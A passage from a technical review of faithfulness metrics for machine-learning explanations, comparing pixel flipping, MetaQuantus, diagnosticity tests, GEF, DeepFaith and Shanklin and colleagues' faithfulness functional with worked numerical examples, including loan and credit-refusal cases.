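| Settings | Relevance propagation | Gradient | Kernel SHAP |
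|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the literature | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Picked to favour relevance propagation | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Picked to favour the gradient | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| Picked to favour Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values. Only numbers in the same row are comparable. The last two wins are narrow, and on ImageNet the gradient stayed ahead whichever method the settings were meant to favour, so manipulating the settings has a limited effect on the results.

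Vandersmissen and Oramas had reached a milder conclusion, that the settings of the insertion and deletion tests change the scores a lot but the rankings only a little. They found correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 between different settings of the same test. Correlations of that size still allow methods with similar scores to swap places, which can change which one ranks first. But they give no reason to expect a method to move from last to first, as relevance propagation did on the digits.

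PGI requires a choice of $k$, the number of features that receive noise. Barr and colleagues varied $k$ while testing integrated gradients with several baselines on a dataset of spam e-mails. A baseline made of e-mails from the opposite class scored best for $k$ up to 11, a sample of the training data from 12 to 41, and the median of each feature above 41. No theory determines which $k$ is right. At the value of $k$ they used, random numbers ranked ahead of integrated gradients with the median baseline.

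To make manipulation harder, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the *mean resilience rank*. The tester ranks the $M$ methods under every setting in an agreed list, giving 0 to the lowest score and $M-1$ to the highest, then divides the ranks by $M$ and averages them over the settings. With three methods, one that came first, with the lowest score, in half of the settings and second in the other half would get 0.17. Three equally good methods would each get 0.33. Averaged over four collections of images, relevance propagation got 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41, but the ranks varied so much between settings that the gap between relevance propagation and Kernel SHAP means little.

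The average rank also depends on which settings are chosen. On ImageNet, the gradient had the worst mean rank, although it scored best in all four head-to-head comparisons that Wickstrøm and colleagues published for that dataset. They acknowledge that a badly chosen list of settings could make manipulation easier, and that the ranks change with the methods compared. A method that ranks second under every setting may also be less useful than one that ranks first under the only setting relevant to the user's question.

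Test results depend on the data as well as the settings. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, ran LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets with between 4 and 1,776 features. They measured faithfulness and sensitivity in two ways each, along with how many features each explanation spreads its importance over. They compared the cases that every model predicted correctly with those that every model got wrong, and found that correct predictions did not always have better explanations. The complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its features seemed to affect explanation quality most. A test result from one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how well an explanation method works on another.

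### Small disturbances and large ones

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduces *MetaQuantus*, which checks how a test responds to disturbances. The test's results should stay about the same after a disturbance too small to change the predicted class, and should shift after one large enough to change it. The tester adds noise to the image or multiplies the model's parameters by random factors, then recomputes the explanations and reruns the test.

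Four numbers from 0 to 1 describe the outcome, and higher is better for all of them:

- *Steady results*: after a small disturbance, how similar the results are to the originals, measured as the p-value of a statistical test for a difference.
- *Steady ranking*: how often an explanation method keeps its place in the ranking for an image after a small disturbance.
- *Changed results*: after a large disturbance, 1 minus the same p-value.
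- *Worse results*: how often a large disturbance makes the result worse.

The summary score is the average of the four. Hedström and colleagues applied the procedure to ten tests, of which two measure faithfulness: pixel flipping and faithfulness correlation. To check the procedure itself, they also invented two tests that ignore the explanation completely. One always returns the same results, and the other draws random results from a different range after each disturbance. The first three rows below are for ImageNet, and all the rows are for disturbances to the model:

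| Test | Steady results | Steady ranking | Changed results | Worse results | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.52 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.45 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Invented: always the same | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Invented: random | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

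Both invented tests failed where they were supposed to. Each also did very well on at least one measure, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that a tester needs both kinds of disturbance to catch a bad test.

The average does not show this. The test that always returns the same results averages 0.50, slightly more than faithfulness correlation, which people use in practice. Users of MetaQuantus therefore need to look at the four numbers separately.

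The ImageNet experiment compared three explanation methods, so a method would keep its place a third of the time if the rankings were random. The figure of 0.33 for faithfulness correlation therefore means that, after a barely noticeable disturbance, its ranking for a single image was no more consistent than chance. Some of this instability would probably appear without any disturbance, because faithfulness correlation draws random sets of features and, in this experiment, filled them with random values. Pixel flipping did better on ImageNet, but on handwritten digits, with six methods to rank, its figure fell to about 0.3.

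The scores in the "steady results" column, by contrast, are better than they look. When two sets of results differ only by chance, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. A sound test with some randomness should therefore score about 0.5 here, and only a test that returns almost identical results can score close to 1.

The expectation about large disturbances is harder to defend. If a model adds up its weighted features, $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, occlusion attributions predict the effect of every removal exactly, so faithfulness correlation gives 1. If the tester scrambles the weights and recomputes the attributions, they are exact for the new model too, and the correct result is still 1. MetaQuantus would give the test zero on both measures of its response to disruption, although both results were correct. Max-sensitivity may have been penalised for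 a similar reason, since the explanations of a scrambled model can be perfectly steady. Hedström and colleagues accept that results will not always get worse after a large disturbance, and do not expect real tests to reach 1 on that measure.

None of the ten tests came close to a perfect average. Across four image datasets, tests of robustness and of parameter randomisation did best, perhaps because they already average over many random changes. The two faithfulness tests were notably inconsistent in their rankings. When Hedström and colleagues tried faithfulness correlation with 12 combinations of fill and set size, its summary scores hardly varied. This is compatible with what Wickstrøm and colleagues found, because a test can be equally steady under two settings and still favour a different method under each. Hedström and colleagues also warn that a reliable test may have no validity.

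### Can a test recognise a random explanation?

Some approaches get closer to validity by comparing two explanations, one of which is very probably better. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) was prompted by conflicts between metrics, such as one over the film-review sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Of four explanations of the model's verdict, LIME's came last on sufficiency and the one made by deleting each word in turn came first. These two swapped places on a test that counts how many words must be removed before the verdict changes.

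To decide which tests to trust, they define *diagnosticity*. If $u$ is a more faithful explanation than $v$, the diagnosticity of a test $F$ is the probability that $F$ also prefers $u$:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Nobody can be certain which of two explanations is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues build pairs in which one is very likely to be. One explanation, $u$, comes from an established method, such as LIME or integrated gradients, and the other gives each word a random number. They prove that if $u$ is more faithful with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the estimate is wrong by less than $\varepsilon$.

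They made 8,000 pairs for each of three text datasets and two models, the language model BERT and a smaller convolutional network (CNN). The table gives the average percentage of pairs in which each test preferred the established method, and the average number of times the model has to run for one explanation:

| Test | BERT | CNN | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
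| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Correlation as words are added back | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
| Correlation as words are removed singly | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the verdict changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the verdict | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

The last test scores far worse than guessing because it usually produces ties, which count as misses. Removing one word seldom changes the model's prediction, so the real explanation and the random numbers usually both fail. The low score therefore doesn't mean that random numbers score higher than real explanations. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are among the most accurate tests and need little computation.

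Even these two miss about a quarter of the pairs, although telling an explanation from random numbers should be much easier than choosing between two serious methods. Some of the misses may not be mistakes, though. If an established method's explanations were no better than random for 10% of the texts, a perfect test would not reliably score them higher there. Chan and colleagues assume that such cases are rare because the established methods draw on the model's behaviour and random numbers do not. DeYoung and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this, since the gradient sometimes did slightly worse than random scores on sufficiency. One of the established methods also finds important words by deleting them, which is how most of the six tests work, so those tests have an advantage on pairs that include it.

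Barr and colleagues made explanations gradually worse, which gives a finer scale than comparing a method with random numbers. They took the correct explanations for a logistic regression on artificial data and shuffled them among a growing share of the cases. The ablation curve got steadily worse, as it should. The measure based on overall shape hardly changed until they had shuffled half of the cases, and PGI did not follow the known order from least to most shuffled. Zheng and colleagues used the same principle when they checked F-Fidelity by adding noise to explanations, but Barr and colleagues had the advantage of starting from explanations they knew to be correct for the model.

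### Models with a known explanation

If a model is simple enough to read, researchers can check the tests against its correct explanation. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one feature. They trained two trees to predict a value calculated from the numbers of circles, squares and crosses in an image. One tree learned from 50,000 artificial images with a black background, and the other from 50,000 similar images with textured backgrounds.

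Each question in these trees concerns a single pixel. The explanation of a prediction consists of the pixels used in the questions that led to it, weighted by a standard measure of how well each question sorts the training examples. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reason that this explanation is perfectly faithful, so any good test should give it a perfect result. They tried four tests on 2,000 further images from each collection: the AOPC, faithfulness correlation, a version that perturbs one region at a time, and infidelity. None of the tests showed the explanations to be faithful, and even the best result was 30% away from the expected value. They conclude that the tests are not reliable enough for real use.

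Strange inputs are less likely to explain the poor results here, because the images have black backgrounds and covering part of one with black leaves an image much like the training data. But two other explanations remain. One is that the features interact, because questions in a tree depend on the answers to earlier ones. As the loan model showed, no attribution can predict the effect of every removal when features interact, so even the best possible attribution may not achieve a perfect infidelity or correlation.

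The pixels on the tree's path may also correctly describe its reasoning without showing how its output changes when they are removed. Suppose a lender's tree first asks about overdue bills. If the applicant has any, it asks about card debt and refuses anyone who has some. If not, it asks about income and refuses anyone whose income is low. For an applicant with both debts and a low income, the path contains overdue bills and card debt. But setting overdue bills to zero only sends the applicant down the other branch, which also ends in a refusal. A removal test would correctly find that the decision stays the same, but it would count this against an explanation that names overdue bills, even though the tree did ask about them.

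Linear models have no feature interactions, but researchers who use them still have to decide what counts as a correct explanation. Barr and colleagues used each feature's weight multiplied by its value, whereas Han and colleagues' model recovery principle uses the weights alone.

A test that works on a simple model may fail on a complicated one, or the reverse. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that their trees rely on single pixels scattered over the whole image, whereas image networks respond to compact local patterns. A test that removes whole regions may therefore suit such networks much better than trees. Tomsett and colleagues tried to build correct explanations themselves, using images generated by rules, but could do so only for very simple models. They gave up the approach because the results did not indicate how the tests would behave with more complex models and data.

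## Can one criterion replace the separate tests?

Two projects from 2025 try to unify the separate tests under one standard. Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF) requires an explanation to change in line with the model. DeepFaith writes ten existing metrics in one notation and trains a network to produce attributions that score well on all of them.

### Changing in line with the model

Hedström and colleagues proposed GEF in response to the fragmented state of evaluation, which they call "pre-paradigmatic". GEF evaluates what they call explanation-to-model alignment. They designed it to integrate existing perturbation tests, so that researchers would no longer need a different one for each task. A report on *Explaining4.0*, the University of Potsdam research project behind GEF, describes it as uniting robustness, sensitivity and faithfulness.

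Alignment could plausibly cover all of these tests. It requires an explanation to change a lot when the model's behaviour does and little when it does not. Robustness tests require small changes in the explanation and randomisation tests require large ones, and both requirements follow from this rule. A constant explanation gets a perfect result on max-sensitivity but fails the rule, because it never changes.

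Hedström and colleagues describe GEF as threshold-free. This is attractive because someone has to choose a threshold, as in the randomisation test, where an SSIM below 0.99 counts as a change. One way to avoid that choice is to apply many perturbations and use a rank correlation to measure whether those that change the model more also change the explanation more.

### Equal distances, unequal changes

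Comparing the two kinds of change requires measuring them. Hedström and colleagues argue that current practice does this badly because it doesn't account for the geometry a model has learned, in which the effect of a step depends on where it starts.

The logistic curve, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability, is a simple example. A step from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 0.231. An equally long step from 5 to 6 raises it by only 0.004, because the curve is almost flat there. The first step changes the output about 55 times as much as the second.

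This can reverse a verdict on robustness. The table treats the curve as a model with one feature and the gradient as its explanation:

| Step | Change in output | Change in gradient | Gradient change per unit of input | Gradient change per unit of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.231 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.23 |
| 5 to 6 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.99 |

The gradient is about 13 times steadier on the upper step when its change is measured relative to the distance the input moved, but about four times less steady when measured relative to the change in the output.

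Differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, can measure a step in the input by its effect on the output. Let $J$ be the model's Jacobian, the table of slopes of each output with respect to each input. The length of a tiny step $dx$ is then $\|J\,dx\|$ instead of $\|dx\|$. Adding up these lengths along the logistic curve from 0 to 1 gives 0.231, the change in the model's output. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, show that the straight path used by integrated gradients can produce flawed attributions. They instead follow the shortest path under a distance derived from the Jacobian.

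GEF also draws on differential geometry. According to the University of Potsdam, it corrects two simplifications common in the literature: treating the model as linear, and assuming that perturbations have a constant effect. The correction matters most for highly complex models. The project also produced a faster version, Fast-GEF.

### What alignment leaves open

As the geometric argument shows, input distance is a poor measure of behaviour, but the argument doesn't determine which output to use instead. Many classifiers compute a raw number and then convert it to a probability with the logistic curve. If the tester uses the raw number as the score, the steps from 0 to 1 and from 5 to 6 both change the score by 1, even though they change the probability by different amounts.

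It also doesn't settle the argument about the gradient of $s = \max(x_1, x_2)$, which switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1) between the inputs (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1). Raising $x_2$ to 1 and then lowering $x_1$ to 0.99 turns the first input into the second, and the score stays at 1 throughout. The distance between the two inputs, measured by the score, is therefore zero, and the gradient's jump looks like a serious fault unless the tester also counts the slope as part of the model's behaviour.

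The result also depends on whether the tester perturbs the inputs or the weights. In the linear model $s = 2x_1 + x_2$ with $x_2 = 1$, raising $x_1$ from 1 to 2 raises the score by 2 but leaves the gradient at (2, 1). If the tester expects the explanation to change with the score, the gradient does badly, even though it gives the model's exact weights, as Han and colleagues' model recovery principle requires. Gradient × input does well because it changes from (2, 1) to (4, 1). If the tester perturbs the weights instead, the gradient changes whenever they do.

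A criterion that compares only the *amounts* of change would also share a weakness of the randomisation test, which cannot detect an attribution with all its signs reversed. Infidelity can detect the reversal because it checks the direction and size of each predicted change in the score.

### GEF's benchmarks

Hedström and colleagues ran GEF on language, vision and tabular tasks and compared a wider range of explanations than most tests can handle. These included:

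- local linear approximations, the family to which LIME belongs
- feature visualisations, which are images generated to show what a part of a network responds to
- language models asked to explain another model's output after the fact
- sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into many features, only a few of them active at once.

Few of the older tests can compare a written explanation with a list of numbers, because the tester must know which features to remove. A criterion based on change requires only a distance between two explanations of the same kind, but the tester still has to choose that distance. For example, "unpaid bills" and "overdue debts" share no words but mean nearly the same thing. If a language model alternated between them, a distance based on wording would be large and one based on meaning would be small.

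The benchmarking used tools from MetaQuantus, according to the project's code page as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. MetaQuantus mostly measures reliability, so a good score would be evidence that GEF measures something consistently, but not that it measures faithfulness.

### Ten metrics in one notation

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, keep the existing metrics and look for what they have in common. They divide them into metrics that use an attribution's numbers and metrics that use only its ranking. The four that use numbers share one formula:

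$$\tau\left[\Big(\sum_{i\in S_k}\phi_i\Big)_{k=1}^{N},\ \Big(\Delta\big[s(x),\,s(x^{\setminus S_k})\big]\Big)_{k=1}^{N}\right]$$

This is faithfulness correlation with some of its choices left open. The tester removes the sets $S_1$ to $S_N$. Here $\Delta$ can be any measure of the observed effect, such as the fall in the score, and $\tau$ can be any correlation between the two lists.

The six ranking metrics remove or add features in order and average how much of the original prediction survives. If $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked of $n$ features, and $\Delta^-$ measures what survives, then the deletion score is

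$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Delta^-\big[s(x),\,s(x^{\setminus T_k})\big]$$

In this notation, the ten metrics differ as follows:

| Metric | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Removes every possible set of features from one input |
| Infidelity | Removes random sets from one input |
| Monotonicity correlation | Removes a fixed series of sets from one input |
| Faithfulness estimate | Removes one set from each of many inputs |
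| Deletion | Removes the highest-ranked features first |
| Region perturbation (the AOPC) | The same, but records the average fall |
| Iterative removal of features (IROF) | The same, but records the share of the prediction lost |
| Positive perturbation | Removes the highest-ranked first until the prediction changes |
| Negative perturbation | Removes the lowest-ranked first until the prediction changes |
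| Insertion | Adds the highest-ranked first to a baseline |

The notation shows that some of the ten metrics overlap, so they amount to fewer than ten independent tests. IROF carries the same information as deletion and the AOPC, so all three rank the explanations of one input identically if they use the same removal rule. The published figures for an explainer of retinal scans fit this. Deletion scored 0.356, and 1 − 0.356 is 0.644, close to the 0.643 for region perturbation and the 0.638 for IROF. Faithfulness correlation and infidelity differ only in whether the tester uses all the sets or a sample.

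When infidelity is rewritten as a correlation, it no longer penalises an attribution whose values are all twice as large as they should be. This change in definition removes one of the disagreements between infidelity and the ranking metrics.

Guo and colleagues also require every attribution to lie between 0 and 1, so an attribution can't show that a feature lowers the output. Suppose a lender's score is debt minus savings, and an applicant has 1 of each. Removing the debt lowers the score by 1, removing the savings raises it by 1, and removing both has no effect. The attribution (1, −1) predicts all three results and has a correlation of 1 over the four possible sets of removed features. With attributions between 0 and 1, the highest possible correlation is 0.71, which requires giving savings a value of 0.

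### An attribution that is best on everything

If one attribution method scored best on all ten metrics, nobody would need to choose among the metrics. Guo and colleagues define a candidate, $S^*$, as the method that gives the highest possible correlation for every input and every collection of sets. The metrics that use numbers are all correlations over some collection of sets, so $S^*$ should score best on each of them.

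Their theorem extends this to the ranking metrics. With only two sets, a correlation is 1 if the predicted and observed effects are in the same order and −1 if they are not. So for every pair of sets, the one with the larger sum of $S^*$ attributions must also cause the larger observed fall. The top $k$ features of $S^*$ have the largest sum of any $k$ features, so removing them must cause the largest fall. This holds for every $k$, so the score falls as fast as possible, and the ranking should be best on deletion and related metrics.

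Everything depends on whether $S^*$ exists. Guo and colleagues write that they establish its existence, but their proposition begins by supposing it. For the refused loan applicant it does not exist. Take three removals:

- Removing income, overdue bills or both debts lowers the score by 0, 1 and 1. An attribution can reach a correlation of 1 here only by giving card debt nothing.
- Removing income, card debt or both debts also gives 0, 1 and 1, and now a correlation of 1 requires giving overdue bills nothing.

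No attribution can do both. Shapley values, which split the credit, get 0.87 on each.

The same failure occurs for rankings in the four-feature model. Ranked by the fall each causes when removed alone, the features are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, so the scores of features 1 and 2 must have a larger sum than those of 3 and 4. But removing 3 and 4 together causes a larger fall than removing 1 and 2 together, so the scores of 3 and 4 must have the larger sum.

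$S^*$ does exist for an additive model in which no feature contributes negatively to the output. With a rank correlation, it also exists for logistic regression under the same condition, because removing a larger sum of contributions always lowers the probability more. But the ranking tests already largely agree on these models. When features interact strongly enough to make the tests conflict, as in the example from Shanklin and colleagues, the theorem does not apply because there is no $S^*$.

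Even where $S^*$ exists, two of the ten results do not follow from the argument. The faithfulness estimate compares attributions across inputs, but a correlation within one input ignores scale. An attribution could have a perfect correlation for each applicant and still have values ten times larger for one applicant than for another, which would distort the comparison between them.

Positive perturbation fails differently, by sometimes favoring a worse ranking. It averages the surviving score up to and including the step where the prediction changes, and a lower average is better. Suppose the best ranking takes the score to 0.6 and then 0.4, where the prediction flips, for an average of 0.5. A worse ranking takes it to 0.7, 0.6 and then 0.1, where the prediction flips, for an average of 0.47. The worse ranking gets the better average because it takes one more step to flip the prediction,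 and the low score at that step is included.

### Training towards it

$S^*$ cannot be calculated directly, so DeepFaith approximates it with a second neural network, the explainer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run existing attribution methods on each training input, 14 of them for images and eight for text and tables.
2. Where several methods give nearly the same attribution, keep one.
3. Score the rest on all ten metrics and discard any attribution that falls below a cut-off on any of them.
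4. Train the explainer, at first mainly to imitate the surviving attributions and later mainly to maximise the correlation in the formula above.

The trained explainer produces an attribution in one pass. For an ImageNet photograph, this took 3.1 milliseconds, compared with 95 for integrated gradients, though these figures exclude training time.

Guo and colleagues tested the system on 12 combinations of data and model. They ranked all the methods on each metric and averaged the ten ranks, so a method that came first on everything would get 1. There were 15 methods for images and nine for text and tables. Six of the 12 results are:

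| Data and model | DeepFaith | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans, image transformer | 3.4 | Kernel SHAP, 4.2 |
| ImageNet, image transformer | 4.4 | Grad-CAM++, 4.9 |
| Film reviews, transformer | 2.1 | Occlusion, 3.6 |
| News articles, transformer | 2.7 | Occlusion, 2.7 |
| Health survey, small network | 1.8 | Gradient and integrated gradients, 2.8 |
| Wholesale customers, small network | 1.8 | DeepLIFT, 2.3 |

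DeepFaith had the best average rank on ten tasks and tied for the best on both news-article tasks, which is a good record for one system across three kinds of data. But some of the methods it was compared with were weak. LIME and Kernel SHAP fit a regression to samples of the model's output, and here they had ten samples per explanation. When an input has more than ten features, that is too few samples for the number of values being estimated.

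The average ranks also show that DeepFaith did not find an attribution that is best on every metric. Such an attribution would have an average rank of 1 on each task. DeepFaith's average ranks range from 1.8 to 4.4, so on every task some other method beat it on at least one metric.

Further evidence comes from an experiment in which Guo and colleagues trained the explainer on only one of its two goals. The table gives the resulting faithfulness correlation, which is the quantity that the theory says to maximise:

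| Data | Both goals | Imitation only | Correlation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 0.217 | 0.032 | 0.101 |
| ImageNet | 0.026 | 0.022 | −0.047 |
| Film reviews | 0.162 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| Health survey | 0.788 | 0.674 | 0.748 |

In all four cases, training for the correlation alone gave a lower correlation than training for both goals. Guo and colleagues attribute this to difficulties early in training, which seems right, since the explainer trained on both goals reached higher values. The derived objective was not enough by itself, and the system relies on existing methods to get started.

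Even the full system's faithfulness correlation on ImageNet is only 0.026, so its attributions barely predict how far the score will fall when a set of patches is removed. The same explainer got 0.884 on monotonicity correlation. Both metrics have the same formula in the common notation, so the gap must come from the choices the formula leaves open: which sets to remove, how to remove them, and which correlation and measure of change to use.

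### Can optimising the metrics show that they are right?

Guo and colleagues describe their optimum as "providing a ground truth from a theoretical perspective", but the attribution that scores best on ten metrics is a good standard for other explanations only if those metrics already measure faithfulness well.

The experiments don't provide the missing support, because Guo and colleagues used the same ten metrics to filter the training examples and to evaluate the final results. A system tuned to a set of metrics should score better on them than methods that weren't, whether or not the metrics measure faithfulness. Zhou and Shah also searched for the best-scoring explanation, but they checked theirs on other tests and on tasks where they knew which features mattered. DeepFaith's other evidence is mostly pictures and examples. Guo and colleagues note that its image attributions focus on meaningful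 regions and that it emphasises words that fit a film review's sentiment, but these are signs of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

All ten metrics alter the input by removing or restoring features, so using ten instead of one doesn't correct errors caused by that shared method. For example, if grey patches make a network classify images as crosswords, an explainer can score well on the removal metrics by finding the patches that most disrupt the network's output when greyed out. None of the ten would reveal this problem. They also don't test small changes to the input, which the gradient describes best.

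None of them changes the model's parameters either, and DeepFaith has an unusual weakness here. Its trained explainer does not use the model to produce explanations, so if a tester scrambled the model's parameters, the explanations would stay exactly the same until someone trained a new explainer. By the reasoning of the parameter randomisation test, the existing explainer would fail completely. In practice, a lender that updated its model overnight would keep sending out reasons based on the old one.

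An average over metrics also depends on which metrics are included. For attributions A, B and C in the four-feature example, averaging the ranks over infidelity, sufficiency, comprehensiveness, AOPC and insertion gives 2.2 for A, 1.8 for B and 2.0 for C, so B ranks first. Adding near-copies of infidelity and AOPC, which rank the three in the same order as the originals, changes the averages to 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. A now ranks first, even though the added metrics provide no new information about the model. DeepFaith's list contains duplicates of this kind, since it counts deletion, region perturbation and IROF separately.

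A fairer trial would leave some metrics out of both the filtering and the training, and use them only to judge the result. Success would show that doing well on some metrics carries over to others. Showing that any of them tracks faithfulness would still require a different kind of evidence, such as results from a model whose workings are known.

### A common form for concepts

Some explanations describe an image through concepts, such as stripes or wheels, instead of pixels. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (Kumar, 2026) proposes a common form for measuring their faithfulness. It uses a *surrogate*, a rule that turns an explanation back into a prediction. The explanation is completely faithful if the surrogate reproduces the model's output for every input. Choosing a surrogate and a metric $d$ then defines a measure of faithfulness.

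The form shows how much the surrogate matters, since a powerful one can make an empty explanation look faithful. If the explanation is a copy of the photograph and the surrogate is the model itself, every prediction will be right, but the explanation won't show which concepts the model uses.

A simple surrogate can also fail to distinguish between attributions. If the surrogate adds up an attribution's numbers, then an attribution that always assigns the lender's whole score to income is completely faithful, as are integrated gradients and Shapley values.

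## Is the disagreement a fault to repair or a choice to justify?

GEF and DeepFaith treat disagreement among the tests as a fault to repair. Shanklin and colleagues think most of it is legitimate. In their view, different criteria check different claims that an explanation could be making, so anyone who uses a criterion has to justify checking the claim it covers. This accounts for many of the conflicts between tests, but some tests are faulty.

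### Three choices in every criterion

To find out what the criteria disagree about, Shanklin and colleagues write them in one form, the *faithfulness functional*. For an explanation $e$ of a model's output at input $x$, it is

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega; s)\right]$$

The formula has three parts to fill in:

- The *comparisons*, $\nu$. Each comparison $\omega$ supplies an altered input $x'$ to set beside $x$, and $\nu$ specifies how often each one occurs.
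- The *assessment*, $\ell$, which rates how well the model's response to one comparison supports the explanation.
- The *aggregation*, $\mathcal{A}$, which combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging them.

A higher result means a more faithful explanation, so criteria where low is good change sign.

Comprehensiveness needs only one comparison, in which $x'$ is the input without the rationale, so the assessment is $s(x) - s(x')$, with no averaging.

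Infidelity uses many comparisons. The tester draws perturbations $I$ and sets $x' = x - I$. The assessment is

$$\ell = -\left(s(x) - s(x') - \phi^{\top}(x - x')\right)^2$$

and the aggregation is the average. This is the original formula with a minus sign in front.

Comprehensiveness and infidelity use the explanation at different points. In comprehensiveness, the explanation determines the comparison, and the assessment is the same subtraction for every explanation. In infidelity, the comparisons are the same for every explanation, and the explanation's numbers serve as predictions in the assessment. The AOPC has the same assessment and aggregation as comprehensiveness and differs only in its comparisons, which was enough to move attribution A from last place to first in the four-feature example.

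Shanklin and colleagues require a rewritten criterion to rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original does. The assessment may use the model only through its scores at $x$ and $x'$, and the tester may not consult those scores when choosing comparisons. Eight criteria fit these rules, and they fall into three groups:

| Group | What counts in the explanation's favour | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
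| Correspondence | The attributions predict or track changes in the score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | The score moves when the tester disturbs the features that the explanation picks out | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI |
| Retained support and invariance | Those features keep the score high by themselves, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency, insertion, PGU |

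### Three possible sources of disagreement

Shanklin and colleagues take from measurement theory the idea that two measures can disagree for three reasons. For example, two researchers may disagree about how many people are poor because they have rival concepts of poverty, where one means a low income and the other means exclusion from ordinary life. Or both may mean a low income but specify it differently, with one counting it per person and the other per household. Or they may agree on the concept and how to specify it, but get different figures because one uses a survey and the other uses tax records, which are both imperfect indicators of the same quantity.

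Two people have rival concepts of faithfulness if they disagree about which facts make an explanation accurate. One might require the model's internal computation to run through the features named, while the other requires only that the score fall when those features are removed. They have different specifications if they agree on what accuracy is but check different claims. They are using imperfect indicators if they estimate the same quantity in different ways, such as the average score over an agreed set of altered inputs.

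Shanklin and colleagues think the second source best explains the differences among their eight criteria. They argue that the differences do not come from rival concepts, because all eight criteria evaluate explanations by the same kind of fact, the model's scores. They also argue that the differences do not come from imperfect indicators, because the rewritten versions reproduce the criteria exactly, so the criteria define different quantities rather than roughly estimating the same one.

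They also have an argument that doesn't depend on the rewriting. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and neither an attribution nor a rationale does. The list (12, 3, 2, 1) could be a prediction of how far the score will fall, a ranking, or a way of picking the top two features. We can't tell which from the word "faithful", so we have to decide based on the explanation's purpose.

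The argument against rival concepts is weaker than it looks, because the functional can include only criteria that judge by scores. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition concerns the model's reasoning process, so it could not have added a ninth row. If a decision tree checks for overdue bills but would have refused the applicant anyway, people who disagree about whether "overdue bills" is a faithful explanation may well have rival concepts of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues do limit their conclusion to the behavioural measures they studied.

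Criteria that define different quantities can also be imperfect indicators of the same thing. The height of a column of mercury and the resistance of a wire are different quantities, but both indicate temperature. Rejecting this possibility for faithfulness requires arguing that there is no single underlying claim for the criteria to indicate. That argument is persuasive for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which plainly check different claims, but less so for the choice between grey and blurred patches, where testers may simply want the best available imitation of a missing feature. Shanklin and colleagues accept that a choice between replacement values can be either a choice between different claims or a choice between imperfect indicators of the same claim.

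### A refusal with room for two reasons

If the purpose of an explanation has to settle what it claims, a real purpose should narrow the choice of criterion. Shanklin and colleagues try this on a procedure for choosing the reasons in a credit refusal notice, which researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022). The procedure compares the refused applicant with a *reference*, an applicant whom the model would approve, and divides the difference between their scores among the factors.

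The score is the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment. Each factor's share is its Shapley value with the reference as the baseline, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares.

Suppose a short credit history and high *utilisation* (the share of available credit in use) add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. Switching utilisation to the reference value lowers the log-odds by 4 if the credit history is still short, and by 0 if it is not. Utilisation's share is the average of these two effects, which is 2, and the credit history gets the same. A notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries.

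But correcting utilisation alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the notice. If the applicant's score were 3.5 above the cut-off, correcting utilisation would reverse the refusal, while correcting either named factor alone would not. If the utilisation figure in the applicant's file were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite the bank's ranking as a criterion in their functional. The tester switches groups of factors to the reference values, using the Shapley weights, and correlates the fall in the score with the fraction of the notice's factors in each group. The table applies this to three possible notices and adds the effect of acting on them:

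| Reasons named | Bank's ranking, as a correlation | Largest fall from correcting one | Fall from correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and inquiries | 0.69 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Missed payments and utilisation | 0.60 | 4 | 7 |
| Credit history and utilisation | 0.43 | 4 | 4 |

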